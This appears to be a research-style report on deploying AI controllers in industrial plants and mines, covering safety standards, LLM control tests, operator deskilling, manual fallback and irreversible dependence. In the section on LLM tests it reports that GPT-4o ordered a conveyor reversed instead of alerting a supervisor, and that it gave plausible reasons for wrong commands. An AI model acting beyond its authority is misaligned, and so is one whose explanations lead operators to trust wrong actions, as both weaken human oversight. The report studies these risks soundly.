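People who write a safety case can convince themselves too easily that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. The same could happen with an AI that has run well for a year. It helps if the reviewers had no part in writing the case and their job is to try to prove it wrong.

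### Standards for AI in safety functions

Mature international safety standards give little help with learned controllers because, according to TR 5469, they don't cover AI and some forbid it. TR 5469 itself provides information rather than requirements, including an example of a classification that starts with the AI's role.

| Usage level in TR 5469 | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|
| A: part of the safety system | The AI decides when to shut the reactor down |
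| B: used to develop the safety system | An engineer uses AI to design the shutdown logic |
| C: outside the safety system but able to affect it | The AI controls the cooling and changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D: outside it and unable to affect it | The AI forecasts sales on an isolated computer |

The classification also depends on how well engineers can check the AI. Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle, Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, and Class III covers AI for which no known methods are good enough. According to TR 5469, there is no known adequate way to control the risks of Class III AI at levels A, B and C. The report covers only AI that has finished learning before use. A learned controller that runs the cooling belongs at level C. A separate shutdown system doesn't move the controller to level D, because a bad controller will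 make that system act more often.

ISO and IEC are turning this work into TS 22440, a specification with requirements. The proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, argues that gaps in the existing standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

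ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining — Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety* (2019), is a safety standard for driverless machines in mining. It covers the machines, their software and the infrastructure around them, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2024. The broad scope makes sense, since the 2014 collision with a water truck had as much to do with how the mine managed road changes as with the haul truck. But the standard's stated scope doesn't specifically mention machine learning, so a mine that adds learned obstacle detection will probably need an additional argument that the detection is safe.

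### Tests of LLMs in industrial control

Researchers have begun to test LLMs on industrial tasks, mostly in small studies that measure whether the LLMs succeed rather than whether they are safe. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes a study in which LLM agents planned work for a modular production system in a laboratory. The researchers gave the agents 50 tasks in ordinary language, and 88% of the plans ran successfully and achieved their purpose.

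Of the 50 plans, 44 succeeded, so the long-run failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. It is also hard to tell from the success rate how dangerous the agents would be. A plan can fail harmlessly because a conveyor is busy or the request, such as "Optimize factory efficiency", is too vague. Another plan might achieve its purpose in a dangerous way and count as a success.

The thesis also reports a test that comes closer to control, in which LLM agents read a series of events and chose the next command. Without extra training, GPT-4o chose correctly in all the routine cases but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward. The right response was to alert the supervisor, but the AI ordered the conveyor to run in reverse to clear a possible jam.

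People rated the reasons GPT-4o gave for its commands in the exceptional cases 4.0 out of 5 on average, although most of the commands were wrong. If a plant relies on an operator to approve each command, a convincing explanation may weaken that protection.

After further training on examples from the system, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right. By the same rule, applied to cases instead of hours, a perfect score on 100 cases still allows a failure rate of up to 3%. The published percentages imply that only 32 of the cases were exceptions, which allows a failure rate of up to about 9% on exceptions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well handle exceptions better without special training, but proving it would take many more test cases.

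It also helps to know what kind of mistake a model makes. In the tank tests by Vyas and colleagues, the models sometimes switched on too much equipment, as GPT-4o-mini did with the worn pump, but never too little. A simple program could block that error by checking each command against a list of the equipment the plan allows. The same number of random mistakes would be much harder to guard against.

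*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a test that separates an LLM's diagnosis from the action it recommends. An LLM may correctly recognise that a reactor has lost cooling and still recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow meter or that the LLM has no authority to take. The test turns each recommendation into a structured record and applies five checks to it.

1. The record is complete and matches the plant's description.
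2. The evidence is available, up to date and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The recommendation deals with the hazard, or passes the decision to someone else.
4. The plant's procedures and the AI's level of authority permit the action.
5. A simulation or a set of rules predicts acceptable consequences over a fixed period.

A recommendation that fails any check gets no score. One that passes them all gets a score S between 0 and 1:

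S = 0.15a + 0.15b + 0.20c + 0.30d + 0.20e

where a to d rate the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the fit with procedures and the physical consequences, and e rates usefulness. An example shows why the checks have to come first. Suppose one recommendation is acceptable but unimpressive, with ratings of 1, 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which give 0.76. Another is perfect except that the AI has no authority to carry it out, so c is 0. The formula alone would give it 0.80 and rank it higher.

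ADMITBench also counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority. This avoids a flaw in many tests, which score a lucky guess higher than a request for help.

The first release covers a reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any model. They wrote both plant descriptions themselves, and the release has no hidden cases that would reveal whether a developer has tuned a model to the published ones. If the engineers who wrote a plant description forgot a hazard, a dangerous recommendation can also pass all five checks.

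### Assuring the limits and leaving the AI uncertified

Many engineers would argue that a company doesn't need to prove much about the AI as long as the AI can't cause an accident. The company can verify the protections around the AI and leave the AI uncertified, as in runtime assurance. Whether the AI is a small network or an LLM then makes little difference to safety.

Under IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, a company doesn't have to certify its ordinary PID controllers, but it can't assume that they cause dangerous faults less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. PID controllers have decades of use behind them, but an AI controller would need 300,000 hours without a dangerous fault to support the same figure, which is a year at 34 plants. Until the AI has that record, the company should assume a higher fault rate and build a better shutdown system to match.

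With that correction, the reply is convincing for sudden accidents that engineers have foreseen, but not for many other harms. TR 5469 defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, which leaves out customers who go without a product. If an AI error triggers a shutdown at the chlorine factory in the earlier example and restarting takes 8 days, waterworks with 5 days of stock go 3 days without chlorine, even though the safety system worked as intended. In the tests by Vyas and colleagues, the safe response to a fouled reactor was to feed it more slowly, which also reduced production.

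A controller can also cause slow damage without exceeding any limit. Suppose a valve lasts for about a million movements. A controller that moves it every five minutes will wear it out in nine or ten years, while one that moves it every 30 seconds will wear it out in less than a year. Each movement is harmless, and the faster controller may even keep the temperature steadier.

Engineers could add limits on how often the valve moves, on product quality and on energy use. But somebody has to think of each limit, and TR 5469 warns that simple limits can constrain an AI so much that it behaves like the limiter and there is no benefit to using the AI.

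Direct testing works well for unplanned stops, because companies can detect and tolerate much higher rates of them than of fatal accidents. Showing that an AI causes fewer than one stop in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of operation without a stop, or about four months at a single plant. Wear takes longer to appear, so the company would also have to open its valves and pumps and compare them with equipment that ran under the old controller.

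## Operator skill and the manual fallback

Companies often plan for operators to take over when an AI controller fails or is switched off. This manual fallback consists of the people, equipment and procedures needed to run the process without the AI. A company can inspect its equipment and read its procedures, but checking whether its operators can still do the work is much harder.

### Bainbridge's ironies

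In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the rest, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it can't control the process. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than average. But automation has removed the everyday control work that used to build this skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

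Suppose an AI running a reactor fails twice a year and the operators have to take over each time. If five crews share the shifts, each crew takes over once every two and a half years on average. If the supplier halves the number of failures, the average interval rises to five years.

Watching the AI is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms can detect abnormal readings, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working.

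Good automatic control can also hide a fault until it is serious. In the reactor with the fouled cooling surface, the controller keeps the temperature at its target by opening the cooling valve further, so nothing looks wrong until the valve is fully open. Someone controlling the valve by hand would probably have noticed that they had to keep opening it.

An AI that only gives advice doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. According to Bainbridge, operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the action themselves, and they get no practice at doing so. She also doubted that they could check the advice properly, because a company usually brings in a computer to consider more information in less time than a person can. The operator can then only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.

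### Hand skill, understanding and awareness

An operator can lose the feel for how far and how fast to move a valve. Suppose a reactor is at 83 °C, the target is 80 °C, and any change in cooling affects the temperature only two readings later. An operator who has forgotten this delay tries to remove the whole error after each reading. The second reading is still 83 °C, so the operator makes the same correction again. The readings run 83, 83, 80, 77, 77, 80, 83, and the temperature keeps swinging. An operator who corrects only a quarter of the error each time gets 83, 83, 82.3, 81.5, 80.9, 80.6 and 80.3.

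Clumsy control also makes it harder to find the original fault. Bainbridge pointed out that the operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the plant or from their own last action.

Understanding the process is a different kind of skill. Operators need it when no procedure fits, for example to work out that feeding the reactor more slowly will help when the cooling valve is already fully open. Bainbridge argued that people build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that they forget much of what they learn only in a classroom. She worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

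A plant can lose those skills through staff turnover even if nobody forgets anything. If it has 20 experienced operators when it hands control to an AI, and 10% of those remaining leave each year, fewer than half are left after seven years. After 15 years about four are left, so if the plant runs five crews, at least one has nobody who has ever run the process by hand.

Even an expert may not know what the process is doing at the moment of failure. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reactor heating up by 2 °C a minute would gain 30 °C in 15 minutes.

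These losses need different remedies. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator has to copy the plant closely to train fast reactions, but a simple one can teach how the process generally behaves. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. Training can't give operators awareness of the process's present state, for which they need good displays and time. Where there isn't time, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. She argued that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

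### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had trained to fly without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), but only two still practised this at least sometimes.

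The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on and in 7 of 48 when flying by hand without the flight director, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which is a busy moment. During this maneuver, flying by hand, they strayed from the assigned speed in 2 of 32 cases with the flight director and in 12 of 32 without it.

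The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required them to keep track of the flight or diagnose a fault.

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who failed to do it |
|---|---|
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
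| Check a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 |
| Check a faulty heading indicator against the others | 6 of 16 |

In a study by Casner and colleagues, only one of the 16 pilots flew the arrival, approach and climb without a navigation error. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong with an instrument, but often didn't work out why. When the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight triggered it at least four times.

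Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This may mean that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, but pilots with weaker skills might also let their minds wander more.

Practice didn't always seem to help. Pilots who reported at least some practice with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than those who reported none. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A plant that runs the same emergency drill every year could have the same problem.

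The study has no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks. The researchers also switched off warnings that would normally identify a fault and told the copilot not to offer help. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure change over time. They reported that people who had learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months kept most of their hand skill but lost much of their memory for procedures. That agrees with Casner and colleagues' results, although complete inactivity is more severe than years of supervising an autopilot.

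### Doctors who work with and without AI

Medicine has before-and-after measurements involving AI itself. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

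That is a worrying drop in only three months, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or doctors may have sent the harder cases to be examined with AI. According to the review, its literature search found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

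| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of attention might therefore appear while people use AI and fade once they stop using it. If so, operators whose AI suddenly fails would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

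There are other possible explanations. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden any harm from the AI.

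### From cockpits and clinics to control rooms

Flying resembles running a plant more closely than colonoscopy does. Pilots and plant operators both supervise automatic systems, follow procedures and diagnose faults from instrument readings. Colonoscopy mainly requires a doctor to spot abnormalities on live video, which is closer to watching a conveyor for damaged ore.

Manual running should be easier in some ways in a plant than in a cockpit, because many processes change slowly and an operator can ask a colleague, consult a manual or shut down. But pilots train regularly in simulators and still fly by hand for part of most flights, whereas an operator may not touch a column's valves for months if an AI controls them.

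Evidence from plants is weaker. Bainbridge cited studies, collected by Edwards and Lees in 1974, in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new target smoothly while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth. These studies compared different people, so they show that experience matters but not how quickly an operator loses skill. There is therefore little evidence for any particular yearly rate of skill loss among plant operators.

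However, skill loss would probably differ between jobs at the same site. Former drivers at a mine with driverless trucks would probably remember how to steer and brake. Directing 78 trucks by radio while keeping track of queues and closed roads is much closer to the tasks that troubled the pilots.

New employees may never acquire the skill. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students used GPT-4 for four 90-minute study sessions. Students with unrestricted access then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints but no direct answers removed the disadvantage. A trainee operator might likewise learn more from an AI that asks for a diagnosis before it recommends an action.

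### Norsk Hydro and life without computers

On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company disconnected its plants from the network and switched many of them to manual work. Its smelters kept running, with more manual work than usual, but the division that presses aluminium into shaped profiles ran at about half its normal output in the first few days. A week after the attack, that division had recovered to about 70–80%, although its building systems unit was still almost at a standstill.

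Workers used paper copies of orders, and some retired employees came back to help. Manual work let Hydro keep supplying many of its customers, but the company estimated that the attack still cost it 550–650 million kroner in the first half of 2019.

The attack is weaker evidence of what happens when a plant loses an AI controller. It mainly disabled office computers and their links to production, while most of the equipment that regulated the smelters kept working. "Manual" often meant copying an order by hand, which is much easier than manually holding a reactor at 80 °C. The company also had people who remembered how to work without the computers, and a site that has used AI for 20 years may no longer have anyone like that.

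Surveys suggest that few organisations could run by hand for long. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. SANS is an American company that trains security specialists, and the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited its survey in November 2026.

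Hydro's profile division would probably not have met the "fully" condition, because it ran for longer than two days but at reduced output. The 15% figure also doesn't separate plants that have lost the ability to run by hand from those that never had it, and it doesn't measure dependence on AI. In its 2023 survey, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Both results could be accurate, because an organisation may be able to run at half output for a day but not at full output for a week.

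Two days would often be too short. The SANS Institute (2025) reported that almost one in five incidents took more than a month to fully remediate. A plant may return to normal running before that work ends, so some of those sites may have needed less than a month of manual operation.

Manual operation can be valuable even at reduced output. In the earlier example, a chlorine factory stopped for 30 days, and waterworks with 5 days of stock and no other supplier went without chlorine for 25 days. If operators had been able to run the factory by hand at 70% of normal output, it would have lost 9 days' production, and the waterworks would have been short of only 4 days' supply after using their stock.

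### A model of lost skill

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model to predict when reliance on AI makes people lose their skills. In the model, H is human capability and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people gain skill from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The last term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small number that allows people with no skill to start learning again.

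In the second equation, K is the AI's capability and D̄ is the average share that others delegate. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H) and when others delegate too. The parameters γ and δ determine how strongly people respond to the AI's advantage and to others' delegation.

With α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, a person with a capability of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of their tasks gains about 0.007 from practice in each time step and loses 0.002 through forgetting. If they delegate nine-tenths, they gain less than 0.001 and lose about 0.022. Their skill grows if they delegate less than about a quarter of their tasks and shrinks if they delegate more. As it shrinks, the AI looks better by comparison, which encourages more delegation.

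Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps. The people started with a capability of about 0.8, and the AI was unavailable in 5% of the steps. Average human capability ended at 0.594 when the AI's capability was 0.85, but at only 0.162 when it was 0.90. Park and colleagues use the term "enrichment paradox" for this collapse in human skill caused by a small improvement in the AI.

They also tested mandatory practice with the AI's capability at 0.90.

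| Tasks that people must do without AI | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Requiring 20% practice preserves 92% more capability than requiring none, as Park and colleagues emphasise, but the resulting capability of 0.305 is still less than half of what people started with. It is also below 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient, which people reach only with 40% practice.

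### How well the model holds up

The evidence for the model's numbers is thin. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate for endoscopy from the Polish study's 21% relative decline over 12 weeks:

β = −ln(1 − 0.21)/12 ≈ 0.02 per week.

A rate can always be chosen to fit a single observation, so the model's match with that observation doesn't test the model. The same formula would give a negative forgetting rate for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, who found more polyps after using AI than before. For aviation, Park and colleagues treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of capability, which assumes that almost every pilot would once have passed.

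Park and colleagues also compared the first equation with school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a measure of delegation. The equation fits the 102 scores closely, but schools, populations and the tests also changed over those years. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, fell by 28 points, 17 of them after 2018, a period that includes the COVID-19 school closures. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't establish a cause. The comparison also leaves out the second equation, so it doesn't test the sudden collapse between 0.85 and 0.90.

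Their most alarming claim is that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. This depends heavily on ε, the small allowance for relearning. If ε is zero, people who have lost all their skill can never regain it. If they stop using AI completely, their capability under the first equation rises from 0 to 0.5 in about 92 time steps when ε is 0.01, and in about 29 when ε is 0.25.

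Park and colleagues give similar recovery times in their main text, 78 and 28 steps, but their supplement gives about 2,000 steps for ε = 0.01, which doesn't follow from the equation. In the same model, the skill of people who delegate everything takes about 146 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.01, which is slower than they could regain it without AI. They stay dependent mostly because they keep delegating.

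A plant's relearning rate also depends on factors outside the model. Former operators, a good simulator or a similar plant that still runs by hand could speed up relearning, while a plant with none of these might have to work out its own process again. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

The model is still useful for thinking about practice. In the simulation, capability fell to 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI, but only to 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. This fits Bainbridge's concern about very reliable automation. But she warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planned practice avoids that problem because everyone knows when the AI is off and why.

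### When practice is more dangerous than the AI

People may control the process worse than the AI does, which gives companies a serious objection to regular manual running. If they do, every hour of practice on the real plant adds risk. At the very least, it costs money. If an AI uses 40% less steam than manual control, as Yokogawa reported for the column in Japan, running by hand a fifth of the time would cut the saving to 32%.

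To see when practice is worth the risk, suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI causes one dangerous fault in 100,000 hours, practised operators cause one in 10,000, and operators who have lost their skills cause one in 500. The safety system should stop most of these faults from becoming accidents. If practised operators run the plant by hand for 5% of the year, or 438 hours, they cause about 0.039 more dangerous faults a year than the AI would have in those hours.

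The benefit of practice depends on how long the plant has to run without the AI. If the AI is unavailable for 100 hours once every ten years, practice prevents about 0.019 faults a year, half as many as it causes. If the outage lasts five weeks instead, practice prevents about 0.16 faults a year, four times as many as it causes. The 0.16 figure is probably too high, because unpractised operators would improve during a five-week outage. If practising for 1% of the year instead of 5% were enough to keep the skill, it would add only a fifth as many faults.

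The objection is much weaker against simulator practice, which puts nobody at risk. The value of this practice depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant and whether operators meet faults they don't expect. A company can also begin practice on the real plant in calm conditions, with the safety system active and the AI ready to resume control. But operators then get little practice with the emergencies in which they are most likely to have to take over.

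For some processes, the best fallback is to stop. If a reactor can shut down safely and customers have enough stock, an inexperienced crew shouldn't try to keep it running just to prove it can. A mine that loses its haulage system could put drivers back in any trucks that still have cabs, but that would bring back the risk of injury that automation had removed, so it might do better to wait for the repair. The mine still needs ventilation in the meantime, so someone on every shift must be able to run the fans without the AI.

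## Why dependence becomes hard to reverse

A company whose operators have lost their skills can train new operators if the plant still has controls they can use and the business can survive while they learn. Dependence on an AI system becomes much harder to undo when the equipment, contracts and market have also changed to suit it.

### From use to irreversible dependence

A site's dependence on AI can range from a convenience to a reliance that is hard to reverse. Managers can gauge it by estimating what the site would lose on its first day without the AI, how much of that loss would remain after a month, and how long it would take to rebuild the ability to operate without it.

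| Situation | First day without the AI | After a month | Rebuilding the old ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | Not needed |
| Reliance | Extra work or cost | Normal output, perhaps with more staff | Days or weeks |
| Dependence | Serious loss of output or safety | Much of the loss remains | Months, which the site can afford |
| Lock-in | Anything from a small loss to a serious one | The company is still paying for the change | Possible, but it costs more than the company would gain |
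| Irreversible dependence | Serious loss of output or safety | Most of the loss remains | Takes longer or costs more than the site can bear |

A site merely uses an AI if its engineers check the AI's maintenance forecasts against their own inspections. Operators who have followed an AI's recommendations on steam flows for two years rely on it, and would waste some steam without it. A mine depends on its driverless haulage system if it has no drivers, even if the trucks still have cabs.

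Lock-in concerns the cost of switching to another system, which can be high even when the AI does nothing vital. Suppose a rival supplier's controller would save a plant 2 million a year, but switching costs 30 million. The plant would need 15 years to recover the money, so it keeps a system it wouldn't buy today. A plant can also depend heavily on an AI without being locked in, if it could replace the AI within a week.

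Whether dependence is irreversible also depends on whether the AI fails suddenly or is phased out. Suppose a chlorine factory needs six months to retrain its operators. If the AI fails without warning, waterworks with five days of stock can't wait that long. If the company plans to phase it out, the operators can train while the AI keeps running.

A site can become more dependent on AI even if the AI doesn't change. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) argues that a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it and replacing it would cause significant disruption. In industry, that reorganisation often starts with the equipment.

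### Trucks without cabs and tanks without spare room

The first driverless haul trucks were essentially ordinary trucks with added computers, sensors and steering motors, as Krishnan explains in the mining publication Skillings. A person could still drive them. When a communications trailer failed at a mine in Western Australia, two driverless trucks stopped and the mine sent operators to recover them by hand, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines safety significant incident report no 286*.

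That recovery nearly went wrong. The system was holding the trucks still to protect another vehicle that had also lost its connection. When someone deactivated that vehicle, the trucks resumed driving themselves just as the operators were about to board. A manual fallback therefore needs good procedures as well as controls for a driver.

Newer trucks may not have a steering wheel. The 100 driverless trucks at the Yimin coal mine have no cabs, according to SlashGear's *These AI-Driven Trucks Are Doing A Lot More Than Just Moving Coal*. Pitts, also in Skillings, reports that leaving out the cab made one 90-tonne-class truck from the Chinese manufacturer SANY shorter and lowered its centre of gravity, so it can use narrower and steeper roads than conventional trucks of its class.

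Designing a pit with narrow roads for driverless trucks saves money because the mine has to dig away less waste rock. But buying ordinary trucks may then not be enough to bring drivers back, because the roads may also need widening. Suppose a pit is 200 metres deep and its access road is 2 kilometres long. To widen the road by 5 metres, the mine has to cut back the wall above it, which is 100 metres high on average, and remove 5 × 100 × 2,000 = 1 million cubic metres of rock. That is about 2.5 million tonnes, or nearly 28,000 loads for a 90-tonne truck.

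A chemical plant can be built to run too fast for people to control, just as a vehicle can be built without a cab for a driver. Suppose a buffer tank separates two units, and a fault can make the flow into the tank exceed the flow out by 2 cubic metres a minute. With 60 cubic metres of spare room, the tank takes 30 minutes to overflow. A company that trusts an AI to correct the flow within seconds might build its next tank with only 6 cubic metres of spare room, which would fill in 3 minutes.

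The smaller tank is cheaper, and it may also be safer if its contents are toxic, because less can leak. But the operators Bainbridge described spent 15 to 30 minutes getting a feel for the process before they took over. The plant would have to run at a fifth of its normal output to give them 15 minutes, assuming the flows shrink in proportion to production.

Companies can loosen tight operating settings much more easily than they can replace small tanks. If an AI has been running a reactor at 168 °C and operators can safely manage only 160 °C, they can lower the target the same day and accept the lost production.

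### Suppliers, crews and competitors

A mine can also pay for driverless haulage without owning any of the system. At Boliden's Garpenberg site in Sweden, Volvo's driverless trucks moved nearly 700,000 tonnes of rock to raise a dam wall, according to Truck News' *Volvo, Boliden move 700,000 tonnes autonomously at Swedish mine*. Volvo provides the trucks, driving software, infrastructure and maintenance as a single service.

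When a supplier provides haulage under contract and owns the trucks and software, leaving may be easier for a customer with a limited project, since it has no expensive equipment to write off. But if a mine bought all its haulage this way and the contract ended, it could be left without trucks, software or the operating data it would need to train a replacement system. The contract could give the mine a right to the data, though the trained model might still belong to the supplier.

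Existing mines can automate through their truck manufacturer, bring in a second manufacturer's system, or retrofit one that works with several makes of truck. Krishnan points out that each option affects training, control-room design, maintenance and safety certification, so a mine that switches suppliers may have to redo all of these as well as change its software.

Roy Hill used a multi-brand system from the Swedish company Epiroc to make its 78 trucks autonomous. That made the mine less dependent on the truck manufacturers but more dependent on Epiroc. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that the trucks took more than three years to move their first 100 million tonnes and five months for the latest 100 million. Much of the difference is probably due to the growing number of converted trucks, but a mine that changed systems could face another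 slow start.

Even if every truck has a cab, a mine needs drivers to return to manual operation. Running 70 trucks around the clock with four crews takes at least 280 drivers. At 10 a week, hiring and training them would take 28 weeks, if enough people apply.

Some former drivers will have moved away or changed jobs. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that many former drivers at the Boddington gold mine now supervise machines from a control room, and that some employees left rather than retrain. An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers, along with welders and flame cutters, to fall by more than 10% by 2028. Enrolment in mining engineering has fallen by more than 60% in ten years, though automation may have little to do with that.

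Companies can restart training if they are willing to pay for it. Evans reports that BHP invested about A$300 million in two centres that train people with no mining experience. Recruitment would be harder at some sites. Thin air and severe weather already made it difficult to find operators for the Zhibula copper mine in Tibet, where 60 driverless SANY trucks work at about 5,400 metres, according to UA.News' *SANY deploys 60 autonomous electric dump trucks at Tibet mine*.

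Competition can keep a company from returning to manual control even when its plant and staff are ready to do so. Suppose a product sells for 105 a tonne and costs 100 to make under manual control or 90 with AI. The first company to adopt AI could return to manual control and still earn 5 a tonne. If its competitors then adopt AI too and the price falls to 95, the company would lose 5 on every tonne it made under manual control.

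A fault that forced the whole industry to stop using the AI would probably push the price up again, which would help producers at their customers' expense. Those customers may also have cut their stocks after years of reliable deliveries, so an interruption they could once have ignored would now shut them down.

### Why early choices last

A technology can become harder to displace simply because many people use it. The economist Brian Arthur published a model of this effect in 1989 and called the effect increasing returns to adoption.

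Suppose new plants choose between a conventional controller and an AI. Cautious companies value the conventional controller at 10 and the AI at 6, and adventurous companies value them the other way round. Each sale of either type makes that type worth 0.1 more to later buyers, because its supplier gains experience and more engineers learn to maintain it. If 60 plants have bought the AI and 10 have bought the conventional controller, a cautious company values the AI at 6 + 6 = 12 and the conventional controller at 10 + 1 = 11. It therefore buys the AI, and so will every company after it.

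In this example, the market tips toward whichever type first leads by more than 40 plants. The winner may depend on the order in which companies happened to buy. Arthur concluded that it need not be the technology that would have served everyone best in the long run.

Paul David had made a similar argument in 1985 about the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices used, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. Their objection also applies to AI. A mine may keep its driverless trucks for 20 years simply because they are safer and cheaper, so persistence alone doesn't prove that a company has made a mistake it can't undo.

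In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma of control, which concerns mistakes that people discover late. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) illustrates it with Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the harm was obvious, control had become, in Collingridge's words, "costly and slow".

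*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's continued use form around it, and part of the resistance to removing it comes from them. For driverless trucks, these groups could include the supplier, the technicians and the managers who promised the savings.

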